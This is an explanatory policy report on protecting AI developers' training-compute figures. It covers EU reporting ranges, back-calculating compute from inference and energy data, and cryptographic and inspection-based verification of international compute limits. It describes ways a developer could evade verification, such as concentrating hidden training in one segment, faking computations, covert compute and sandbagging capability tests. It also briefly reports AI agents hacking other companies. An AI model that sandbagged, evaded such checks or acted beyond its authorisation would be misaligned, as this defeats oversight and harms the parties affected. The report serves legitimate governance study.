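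Webb and colleagues object to using the same percentage margin for every business. A 10% margin around an ice-cream shop's three employees runs from 2.7 to 3.3, which hides nothing, while the same margin around Disneyland's 36,000 is needlessly wide. They recommend a smaller percentage margin for larger businesses. That makes sense for employment figures but would be a poor choice for training compute, because percentage errors in compute carry over to the efficiency multiplier, and the developers with the largest training runs probably have the most valuable methods to protect.

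### What this costs a regulator

Noise can put a model on the wrong side of a regulator's threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and noise of 0.29, Lab A's 2.4 × 10^25 would appear to be below the threshold 9% of the time, and a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 would appear to be below it 39% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute, which was slightly below the threshold, would appear to be above it 48% of the time.

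American statisticians have had a broader version of this argument. The US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order issued in June, bans added noise in the products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes rounding, grouping and ranges the preferred methods and allows withholding only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust, but accepts that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of published data. The order doesn't cover reports by AI developers, but a regulator that had to justify a fine with a deliberately altered number would probably face the same complaint about accuracy.

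Critics of the order expect it to badly damage statistics on small places. Jarosz, Lee and Dick note in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) that officials still allow probabilistic rounding, in which chance decides whether a figure goes up or down. On a logarithmic scale, Lab A's 25.38 would become 26 with a probability of 38% and 25 otherwise. This avoids a consistent bias, but it doesn't help show which side of a threshold a developer is on. A developer at 24.9 would usually report 25, as would Lab A.

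Rounding to the nearest power of ten has a similar defect, because "10^25" would cover everything from 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25, on both sides of the threshold. A band that starts at the threshold hides just as much but never puts a correctly reported model on the wrong side. The regulator loses only the ability to see how far above the threshold a model is.

That loss matters if the threshold changes. Suppose the regulator raises it to 3 × 10^25 FLOP because algorithms have improved. The regulator can no longer tell from Lab A's old report whether the rules apply, so it has to ask again. If Lab A answers that it is below the new threshold, anyone who sees both answers knows that it used between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the lower limit on its multiplier rises from 5 to 16. A yes or no would have revealed less than a band the first time, but yes-or-no answers also reveal more with each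 new threshold. The regulator could avoid asking again by collecting the exact figure in confidence and publishing only the band, but the developer would then have to trust the regulator not to leak the exact figure.

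## The European Union's reporting form as a test of ranges

The European Union's Model Documentation Form lists the most sensitive numbers twice, as exact figures for the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models) and as ranges for the authorities of the member states. Both also receive other numbers in full, so one can check whether the ranges hide what they seem to hide.

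The form is an appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily to show how they meet the AI Act's documentation duties. Signatories must have the information ready when they release a model in the EU and keep old versions of it for ten years. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

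### Who gets which figure

| Fact | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 FLOP |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges: under 1 month, 1–3 months, 3–6 months, over 6 months |
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges, from 1–500 million to over 1 trillion |
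| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure |
| Energy used for training | At least two significant figures | The same |
| Compute for a sample inference task | At least two significant figures | The same |

Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a question.

A third group, companies that build products on the model, gets the parameter range but not the figures for compute, time, energy or amount of data. Such a company may also be a competitor, so this is probably the form's most important restriction.

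Developers generally send the figures to regulators only on request. The AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose when it asks, and may request only the items it strictly needs. A national authority has to make its request through the AI Office, mainly when it is checking a high-risk product that one company built on another company's model. But a developer whose model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold must notify the Commission without being asked.

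Article 78 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires authorities to protect trade secrets, keep the data secure and delete it once they no longer need it. National authorities and the Commission must consult the authority that supplied confidential information before disclosing it. They may also share such information with regulators outside the EU under confidentiality agreements, so more people may see it than the form's columns suggest.

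Legal scholars disagree about whether these rules protect developers too much. An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 lets companies use claims of trade secrecy to obstruct regulators. Margoni and King (2026), however, point out in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosures that EU law requires, and that the EU's Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of secrecy in a case about personal data. In their view, a developer should have to prove that a fact is secret, and an authority should decide. They also describe the Act's general design, in which more sensitive information goes to fewer people under stricter confidentiality. The two columns fit that design, and a leak from a national authority should do less damage because the authority never had the precise number.

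### Recovering compute from the inference figure

National authorities can use the form's figure for inference compute to calculate a much more precise number than the one in their compute box. The form includes this figure because the Act requires developers to document their models' energy consumption. A footnote explains that the energy used in inference depends on more than the model itself, so developers report the computation instead, along with the task they measured, such as generating 100,000 tokens.

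Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter. So

active parameters ≈ inference FLOP ÷ (2 × tokens generated)

Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens, which took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A national authority sees "10^25" in the compute box. It also sees 2.0 × 10^16 FLOP for generating 100,000 tokens, and 3 × 10^13 tokens of training data:

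- 2.0 × 10^16 ÷ (2 × 10^5) = 10^11 active parameters
- a data entry of 3 × 10^13 means between 2.5 and 3.5 × 10^13 tokens
- 6 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^13 = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP
- 6 × 10^11 × 3.5 × 10^13 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The tenfold range has shrunk to a 1.4-fold one. Rounding in the inference figure widens it slightly, to between 1.46 and 2.15 × 10^25. The narrower range removes nearly all the error that the tenfold range adds to an efficiency multiplier.

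The same arithmetic works on models whose details are public. Each range below assumes that the developer reported inference compute for 100,000 tokens and rounded its training tokens to one significant figure.

| Model | Data entry (tokens) | Pre-training compute an authority would calculate (FLOP) | Pre-training compute from the published details (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 × 10^13 | 2.1 to 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
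| Beam | 2 × 10^13 | 2.1 to 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 × 10^13 | 7.4 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 × 10^13 | 3.6 to 6.1 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Both columns rely on the same formula, so this tests only how much precision is lost to rounding. The widest range spans a factor of about 1.7. For Llama, an authority wouldn't need the inference figure, because the model uses all its parameters for every token and its name includes the parameter count. The form uses "Llama 3.1-405B" as its sample entry for a model's name, a few boxes above the one that gives the parameter count as a range from 100 to 500 billion.

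The calculated range can even be narrower than the uncertainty the Commission accepts in the AI Office's figure. The European Commission's guidelines on counting compute allow an estimate that is within 30% of the true value in the developer's best judgement. They set this margin for legal thresholds and don't mention the form. If it applies to the form too, an entry of 2.4 × 10^25 could mean anything from 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25, a 1.9-fold range, and the second significant figure would add little information.

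The order-of-magnitude entry has a different problem, because neither the form nor its sample entry shows how to round. DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would become 10^24 if the developer kept only the exponent and 10^25 if it rounded on a logarithmic scale. An authority that doesn't know which method the developer used can't tell which tenfold range the entry stands for.

### Where the inference calculation can go wrong

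The weakest input is the amount of data. The form asks for the size of the training data, but the formula needs the number of tokens processed, including repeats. Model G, one of the Commission's examples, made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. An authority that used the dataset's size would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164. The error would be smaller for Beam, but if Reflection entered the 13.7 trillion unique tokens instead of the 23.8 trillion processed, the calculated range would be 1.3 to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which excludes the true figure.

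An authority may be able to correct this using the form's description of the training process, which both sets of regulators receive. The recommended length is 400 words, and the sample text mentions how many times the developer passed over the data, so a developer that followed the sample closely would supply the missing number.

The inference figure also depends on the method. If the developer measured one very long answer instead of many short ones, attention would add computation, and the authority would overestimate the number of active parameters. Reading a long prompt before answering would have a similar effect. A developer could also multiply the chips' running time by their peak speed, which would give a far higher figure because chips often run well below that speed when generating text. The description of the task should usually reveal such problems. The form's samples show why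 the figure needs checking, since 5.1 × 10^17 FLOP for 100,000 tokens would imply a model with about 2.6 trillion active parameters, though the two samples probably weren't meant to describe the same model.

The calculation also covers only pre-training, but the compute box may cover much more. For a model that may pose systemic risk, the Commission's guidelines count all computation that contributes to its capabilities. This includes generating private synthetic data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the computation for all 100. For other models, only computation that directly updates the parameters counts. The guidelines leave out the training of a teacher model used for distillation, the training of reward models, failed experiments and recomputation to save memory.

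A mismatch between the two figures can be informative. Suppose Beam's total, with reinforcement learning, reached 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A national authority would see "10^25" in the compute box but calculate at most 3.5 × 10^24 for pre-training. If the entry means at least 10^25, then at least 65% of the compute went into something other than pre-training. The authority could then use the two figures together to estimate how the developer divides its compute.

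If the developer whose model has 10^11 active parameters ticked the range from 500 billion to 1 trillion total parameters, the model uses between 10% and 20% of its parameters for each token, a design detail that the compute total doesn't reveal.

### Recovering compute from energy

Energy gives a second estimate that needs neither the parameters nor the training data. It depends on how much power each chip draws:

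compute ≈ (energy ÷ power per chip) × peak speed × utilisation

The power has to include the chip's share of the server, networking and cooling. None of these is on the form, so the values here are assumptions. Suppose the developer reports 2.0 × 10^4 megawatt-hours and trained on H100s that each drew 1.4 kilowatts in total:

- 20 million kilowatt-hours ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 14.3 million chip-hours
- 14.3 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second ≈ 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed
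- at 35% utilisation, about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The authority wouldn't know the utilisation. With the usual range of 20% to 60%, and power between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, the total could be from 9.0 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This fourfold range is narrower than a tenfold band but much wider than the inference estimate's. The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilisation, which here would give 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, over 40% too high.

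If the type of chip is also unknown, most of the advantage disappears. An older A100 does about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second at its peak, and a GB300 does 2.25 × 10^15. If the A100 draws 0.8 kilowatts and the GB300 draws 2 kilowatts, the GB300 does three times as much arithmetic with the same energy. The possible total then runs from 5.4 × 10^24 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a ninefold range.

Number formats add further uncertainty because the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that used 8-bit arithmetic could therefore have performed more FLOP than an estimate based on the 16-bit peak speed would show.

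Only the AI Office gets the chip-days for each type of chip, but national authorities may still find out which chips the developer used. They receive the developer's explanation of how it measured compute and energy, and a developer that started from chip records might well describe those records. They also see the hardware used for the inference task, which may differ from the training hardware but shows which chips the company owns or rents.

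Unlike the inference estimate, the energy estimate may include post-training. If the developer included reinforcement learning in its energy figure, the authority would convert that electricity into FLOP too, probably at too high a rate, because utilisation is lower during reinforcement learning. If the developer counted only pre-training, the energy estimate would also miss the rest of the training.

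Dividing the 1.5 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the inference calculation by the full-speed total of 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP gives a utilisation of 29% to 41%. The time range can be used to estimate the size of the cluster. If training took one to three months, 20,000 megawatt-hours means an average power of 9 to 28 megawatts, or roughly 6,600 to 20,000 H100s.

### Making the coarse column consistent

The EU could fix most of this by giving national authorities coarser energy and inference figures. If these authorities saw inference compute only as an order of magnitude, they would know the active parameters only to within a factor of ten. Multiplied by the 1.4-fold range for the data, this uncertainty would give a 14-fold range for compute, slightly wider than the one in the compute box. The AI Office would keep the precise numbers. National authorities would lose some detail about energy, but they are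 unlikely to need a second significant figure to check whether a recruitment tool or a medical product complies.

Statistical agencies withhold extra cells for the same reason, but they know which figures add up to which totals. On the EU's form, a technical approximation links boxes in different sections, and the link is easy to miss.

Even consistent bands wouldn't protect the most useful material on the form, which is in words. Both sets of regulators can request a description of the main steps in training, 200 words on how and why the developer made its key design choices, and an account of how it selected and processed its data. A rival that obtained candid answers would learn where an efficiency gain came from. Developers can keep these descriptions general, which is all the form requires, but it is harder for them to be vague about a number with two significant figures.

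### The public summary of training data

The public gets a separate document with much wider ranges. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) offers three ranges for the amount of training text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so even a reader who knew that a model in that range had 10^11 active parameters could conclude only that one pass of pre-training through the data took between 6 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

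The top range has no upper limit, and recent large models such as DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Beam and Qwen3 would all fall in it. A developer could tick the same box for 14 trillion tokens or 36 trillion, so the answer would hardly help a rival estimate the developer's compute. The summary covers data after processing but before training, so it wouldn't show repeated passes over the same data.

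The Commission says it chose "three very broad ranges" to protect the way developers select their data and train their models. Copyright holders, the summary's main intended users, care more about which works a developer used than about the total number of tokens. Margoni and King argue that the template gives developers too much discretion and identifies too few datasets, so a summary can meet the formal requirements without letting anyone check it.

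The summary's section on synthetic data may still help a rival estimate efficiency. Developers must say whether they trained on text from other AI models, including through distillation, and name those models if they are on the market. If they used their own unreleased models, they must provide some information about them, but not the training compute. If Lab A disclosed a stronger teacher model, rivals would have reason to doubt that its multiplier of 20 came from better algorithms. They still wouldn't know how much the teacher contributed, and synthetic data is common enough that a "yes" alone is weak evidence.

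### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission couldn't penalise a developer that failed to provide this information. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as security against model theft, access for outside evaluators, monitoring after release, and copyright. The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright alone. Many developers had published only a thin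 summary of their training data or none, so the public has learned even less from the published ranges than their width implies.

Neither account mentions a request for training compute. The AI Office may have asked for it privately, but no public evidence yet shows how developers fill in the precise boxes or whether any national authority has obtained the coarse ones. Many of those authorities were slow to start. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026.

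A July amendment to the AI Act also reduced the national authorities' role. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it gave the Commission exclusive supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities therefore have less reason to request the form for a developer's own products. They would now request it mainly for high-risk systems that other companies built on the model, which is the case the form already emphasises. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so the duty to document models, which had applied since August 2025, remains.

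In October the Commission published draft rules on who may see the evidence in its investigations of those AI systems. Rijo reports that platform and model operators would get access to the file only through outside advisers. The draft doesn't cover requests for the model form, but it adds a safeguard that banding can't provide by limiting who reads a precise figure.

The AI Office may soon have a reason to request more documentation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, although lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. By 4 December, both companies were expected to face EU investigations, according to *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (Cyprus News Agency, 2026). But those cases concern security, and the office could ask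 for training compute only if it strictly needed the figure for its work.

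## Checking an agreement without revealing the compute figure

If rival states agreed to limit AI training, each would want to check the other's large runs. Often the verifier (the state or agency doing the checking) needs to know only whether a run stayed under the limit, and a yes or no answer is the coarsest possible band for reporting compute.

The US and China are still far from needing such a check. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The technology isn't ready either. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no AI verification technology is mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on it. Shih, Song and colleagues sort the methods in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) into those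 based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and find that their maturity varies.

How much a rival learns from the single bit depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight international proposals, four of which would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Lab A's model has an effective compute of 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so a rival would learn only that the efficiency multiplier is above 0.47 from a verdict of "under 10^27", which is useless. If the verdict were "under 10^26", the rival could infer a multiplier above 4.7.

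A strict limit reveals more because developers would train right up to it. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, rivals could assume that Lab A had used nearly all of it, and divide the new model's effective compute by 10^25 to get almost the exact multiplier. Cryptography can't prevent this, since everyone knows the limit. The figure stays well hidden only if the limit is loose enough for developers to stay far below it.

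### Sealed records with spot checks

A developer can commit to its training records without showing them by giving the verifier a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the records. Nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the records. Changing one digit in the records produces a completely different string, so the developer can't alter them unnoticed once the verifier has the hash.

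A rival could easily work out the compute figure from a hash of that figure alone. With three significant figures, there are only 900 possible values between 10^25 and 10^26, so the rival could hash them all and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

For a whole training run, the check could work like this:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one, it sends the verifier a hash of the training data, the settings, and the parameters at the start and end.
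2. After the run, the verifier picks some segments at random.
3. The developer gives the records for those segments to trusted chips in a sealed-off room. The chips check the records against the hashes, repeat the training and see whether the parameters come out as recorded.
4. The chips add up the compute for all the segments and release only whether the total is under the limit.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this kind of partial re-running. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a fuller system in which devices on the data centre's network create the hashes automatically, so the developer can't choose what to record.

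If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 random checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of its records. If half the records are false, ten checks give a 99.9% chance. But a developer could also put all its hidden training into one segment, and in a run of 1,000 segments, 300 random checks would miss that segment 70% of the time. The parameters would change far more during that segment than one segment's training could explain, so the verifier should also check the segments with the largest changes. It should also check that the run began with random parameters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that a developer might fake the results of computations it never did, and that catching this takes further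 tests.

Both sides must trust the devices that make the hashes and the chips that repeat the training. The number of hashes can also leak information. If each hash covers a fixed number of tokens, the verifier can count the hashes to get the size of the training run in tokens, and then needs only the number of active parameters to calculate the compute. A developer could hide the count by sending dummy hashes at a constant rate, whether or not it was training.

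*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says such proofs of training still require research and development. Stock exchanges already use commercially available devices that copy network traffic. But Cankaya notes that the traffic between chips during training is much heavier, and that some components needed for a version secure against a hostile state don't exist yet.

### Proving that a sealed number is below the limit

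A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies such proofs to language models and adds succinctness, meaning that the proof's length and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation.

Comparing a sealed number with a limit is the easy part. In units of 10^23 FLOP, Lab A used 240 and a limit of 10^26 is 1,000. Lab A has to show that the difference, 760, isn't negative:

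- Lab A seals the number 240 in a type of commitment that allows arithmetic on sealed numbers. The verifier can then produce a sealed version of 1,000 − 240 without opening it.
- Lab A writes 760 in binary, as 1011111000, and seals each of the ten digits separately.
- It proves that every sealed digit is 0 or 1, and that together, with their place values, they add up to the sealed difference.

Ten binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 1,023, so the check would fail if 1,000 minus the sealed number were negative. The verifier learns only that the sealed number is at most 1,000. An ordinary computer can run the whole check in a fraction of a second.

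It is harder to prove that the sealed number is true. If Lab A had used 2,400 units and sealed 240, the proof would still pass. A complete proof therefore has to cover the training itself. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), cryptographers can prove each parameter update separately and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving training as substantially harder than proving that a finished model produced a given answer, and even that is slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The processing takes about 5.3 × 10^13 FLOP, or half a second on the same chip at 35% utilisation, so the proof took about 1,600 times as long.

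That would be infeasible for an entire frontier run. Cankaya therefore treats these proofs as a "plan B" and would apply them only to random samples. At that system's speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests to the model broke the rules.

Some proofs take less computation but establish something other than a limit on training compute. *zkLLMPoT* certifies that a sealed model reaches a stated result, such as a particular loss, on a set of test sequences. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that the computation needed for this kind of proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and for the same reason the proof can't show how many steps there were. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closest to a threshold proof. Its method reveals only hashes, budgets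 and whether the training followed an agreed policy, but it covers only fine-tuning that changes a small part of a model.

With a proof, neither side has to trust the other's chips, guards or inspectors, but the proof can still leak information. Cankaya points out that the standard systems hide the values of a model's parameters but make its architecture public, because the proof is built around it. A rival would therefore learn the parameter count, one of the two inputs to the parameters-and-tokens formula. Researchers have built a version for image-recognition networks that hides the architecture and reveals only the model's approximate scale, but even the approximate scale is too much to disclose for this purpose.

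### A data centre that both sides have inspected

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) proposed installing simple verification hardware in each side's data centres and building a separate, neutral data centre that both sides have checked. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains how the two would work together. The hardware creates commitments while the developer's computation runs. Later, the developer brings its data to the neutral data centre, where the commitments show whether the data is genuine. Code that both sides have read then runs the agreed tests, and only the results leave the building.

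Neither side can be sure what the other's chips really do. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and operate the computers, while people the developer trusts control the room around them, block stray signals and search anyone who leaves. Cankaya would use at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and a verdict is released only if their results match. CIVET, a system developed for nuclear arms control, is a precedent. It analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only a "go" or "no-go".

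A hostile computer in such a group could still send a message by giving a wrong answer. The computers would then disagree and produce no verdict, and the missing verdict would give the verifier one bit. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many such faults to tolerate. One bit at a time is far too slow for stealing a model's parameters, but the compute figure can be conveyed in only a few bits. Five bits can distinguish 32 values, which is enough to divide a tenfold band into steps of about 7%. A hostile computer could send them over five audits by blocking some verdicts and letting others through, so even a tolerance of a few faults may be too high.

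Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. A related commercial technology, confidential computing, already exists and uses security features in the chips to run approved code on private data without exposing it. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated its use in testing AI models. Harack considers it good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Baker and colleagues are also wary, and mention a graduate student who broke a highly certified Intel security component with a laptop.

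### Inspectors who report only the verdict

The simplest method is to let inspectors see the compute figure and report only whether it is under the limit. The EU's AI Office already does something similar by collecting exact figures in confidence, though its staff don't work for a rival state.

This could begin much sooner than the others. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would start by giving inspectors continuous access to the chips, then switch to tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips once those were ready. Baker and colleagues note that interviews and whistleblower programmes also need little new technology, but how well they work depends on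 how many people are involved in a violation and how well they lie.

Keeping the compute figure secret depends entirely on the inspectors' discretion. Harack observes that people can inspect a program byte by byte to make sure it retains nothing, but they cannot check a human inspector this way. Guards can stop an inspector from leaving with a disk of parameters, but not from remembering a compute figure such as 2.4 × 10^25. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own treaty.

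### Runs that nobody declares

Checking a declared run is of little use if the developer has hidden a larger run elsewhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how to rule this out by compute accounting. The developer shows that none of its workloads contributed to a run above the limit, and that the workloads together account for the full capacity of its data centres. Compute accounting also requires knowing where the chips are, so Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

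Verifiers could use power meters to look for workloads missing from the accounts, but a meter alone is a weak check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured A100 chips and found that power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format.) Re-running the declared work and making several further assumptions lowers the figure to 0.059. Part of that reduction depends on knowing the chips' clock speed, which no verifier can yet establish.

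Power meters installed to detect hidden work also record the energy used by everything else, including the declared run. A verifier that knows the type of chip can convert that energy into compute to within about a factor of four, as with the EU's form. Sealing the compute figure therefore achieves little if the electricity readings are open, so those readings would also have to go into the inspected data centre.

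In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish only the share of their compute that goes to each use. In one example, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% under an agreement to slow down. They argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. Shares reveal less than amounts, but a rival with a good estimate of a company's total compute capacity could calculate the amounts from the shares. The amount for capabilities research would cover all of the company's work in that area, so it would give only an upper limit on the compute used for a single training run.

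### Whether total FLOP is enough

Cankaya doubts that states should aim to verify total FLOP at all. A treaty might require developers to keep their models' reasoning readable, to deploy only approved models, or to prevent certain uses. A compute total provides almost no evidence of compliance with any of these requirements, and Cankaya expects it to be insufficient against covert development or deployment. In the working paper, Cankaya therefore calls for evidence detailed enough to identify every pass through a model, and asks readers whether this is "trying too much".

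Baker and colleagues raise a related concern that a rule such as "trained with fewer than X FLOP" may not capture the policy goal behind it. A compute limit is only one of the rules on models, data and code that their proposals cover.

If Cankaya is right, hiding the compute figure is no longer a separate problem, because the verifier's system would have to handle complete records of training and use, including the model's parameters. A system secure enough for those records could also protect one number. If it failed, it would expose far more than the developer's efficiency multiplier. For a treaty that needs only one bit, though, collecting all these records would create a large risk for little benefit.

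### A limit that loosens over time

A fixed limit gets weaker as algorithms improve, so *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to lower it. To keep the same capability out of reach, the limit has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a level that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b already exceed by a factor of four or five. It requires approval and monitoring above 10^22 and leaves smaller runs alone. With steady progress, the smaller runs would catch up quickly:

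| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit equivalent to 10^24 FLOP after two years | Time until 10^22 FLOP achieves what 10^24 does now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

Scher and colleagues would slow this down by restricting research on algorithms, and their thresholds can change after the treaty takes effect. But whoever revises the limit needs to know how efficient training has become, especially at the most efficient developer, which has the most reason to hide its multiplier. Lab A needs a quarter as much compute as the best public model at its level. If officials set the limit using public models, Lab A could reach the forbidden capability with a quarter of the permitted compute. If they cut the limit to a quarter to stop Lab A, it would be four times stricter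 than necessary for everyone else.

An inspectorate could collect the multipliers in confidence and publish only the new limit, but the limit would also reveal information. Suppose public models became six times as efficient in a year and the inspectorate cut the limit by a factor of 24. Every developer would realise that someone was about four times as efficient as the public models, and could probably guess who from benchmark scores.

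Averages across the field are less sensitive. Fist and colleagues think that most or all frontier companies in the US and China already understand industry-level technical metrics well, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries. They are more cautious about specific breakthroughs. But an average describes the typical developer rather than the leader. With only three or four contributors, it also has the same weakness as the totals that the p-percent rule blocks.

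Estimates from open models require no disclosure from secretive companies. But they lag behind the frontier, and some open models are distilled. A strict treaty would also cut off the supply of new large open models to measure. Officials could allow for the lag with a safety margin of about a factor of four, assuming a nine-month lag and sixfold yearly progress.

Capability tests are the most promising source. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects them as the main trigger for a pause because they can't cover every risk, but recommends them for recalibrating a compute limit. They would work best under a limit strict enough that everyone trains close to it. Suppose the best compliant model scores 2.0 on the capability index in the treaty's first year and 2.3 in the second, under the same limit. At a slope of 0.168, the best recipe has become six times as efficient, so the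 limit must fall to a sixth of its original level to hold new models at 2.0. This calculation doesn't require any developer to report its compute. The slope is still uncertain, and the limit would have to fall by a factor of 4.5 if the slope were 0.20, or 12 if it were 0.12.

A developer could defeat this by making its model do badly on purpose. Harack and colleagues call this sandbagging and list it among the open problems of testing. The developer could also keep its best model private. A proof like the one in *zkLLMPoT* could certify an unreleased model's loss without exposing its parameters, but it couldn't show that the developer had no better model.

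Limiting measured capability directly would remove the need for a multiplier, but Scher and Thiergart consider the science of capability evaluations to be in its early stages. A compute limit also has the advantage of applying before training starts, even if officials adjust it after each round of tests.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed compute limit can hold back a capability indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. For that purpose, a rough multiplier may be enough. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and a limit is too high by a factor of 2, governments lose less than five months of preparation.
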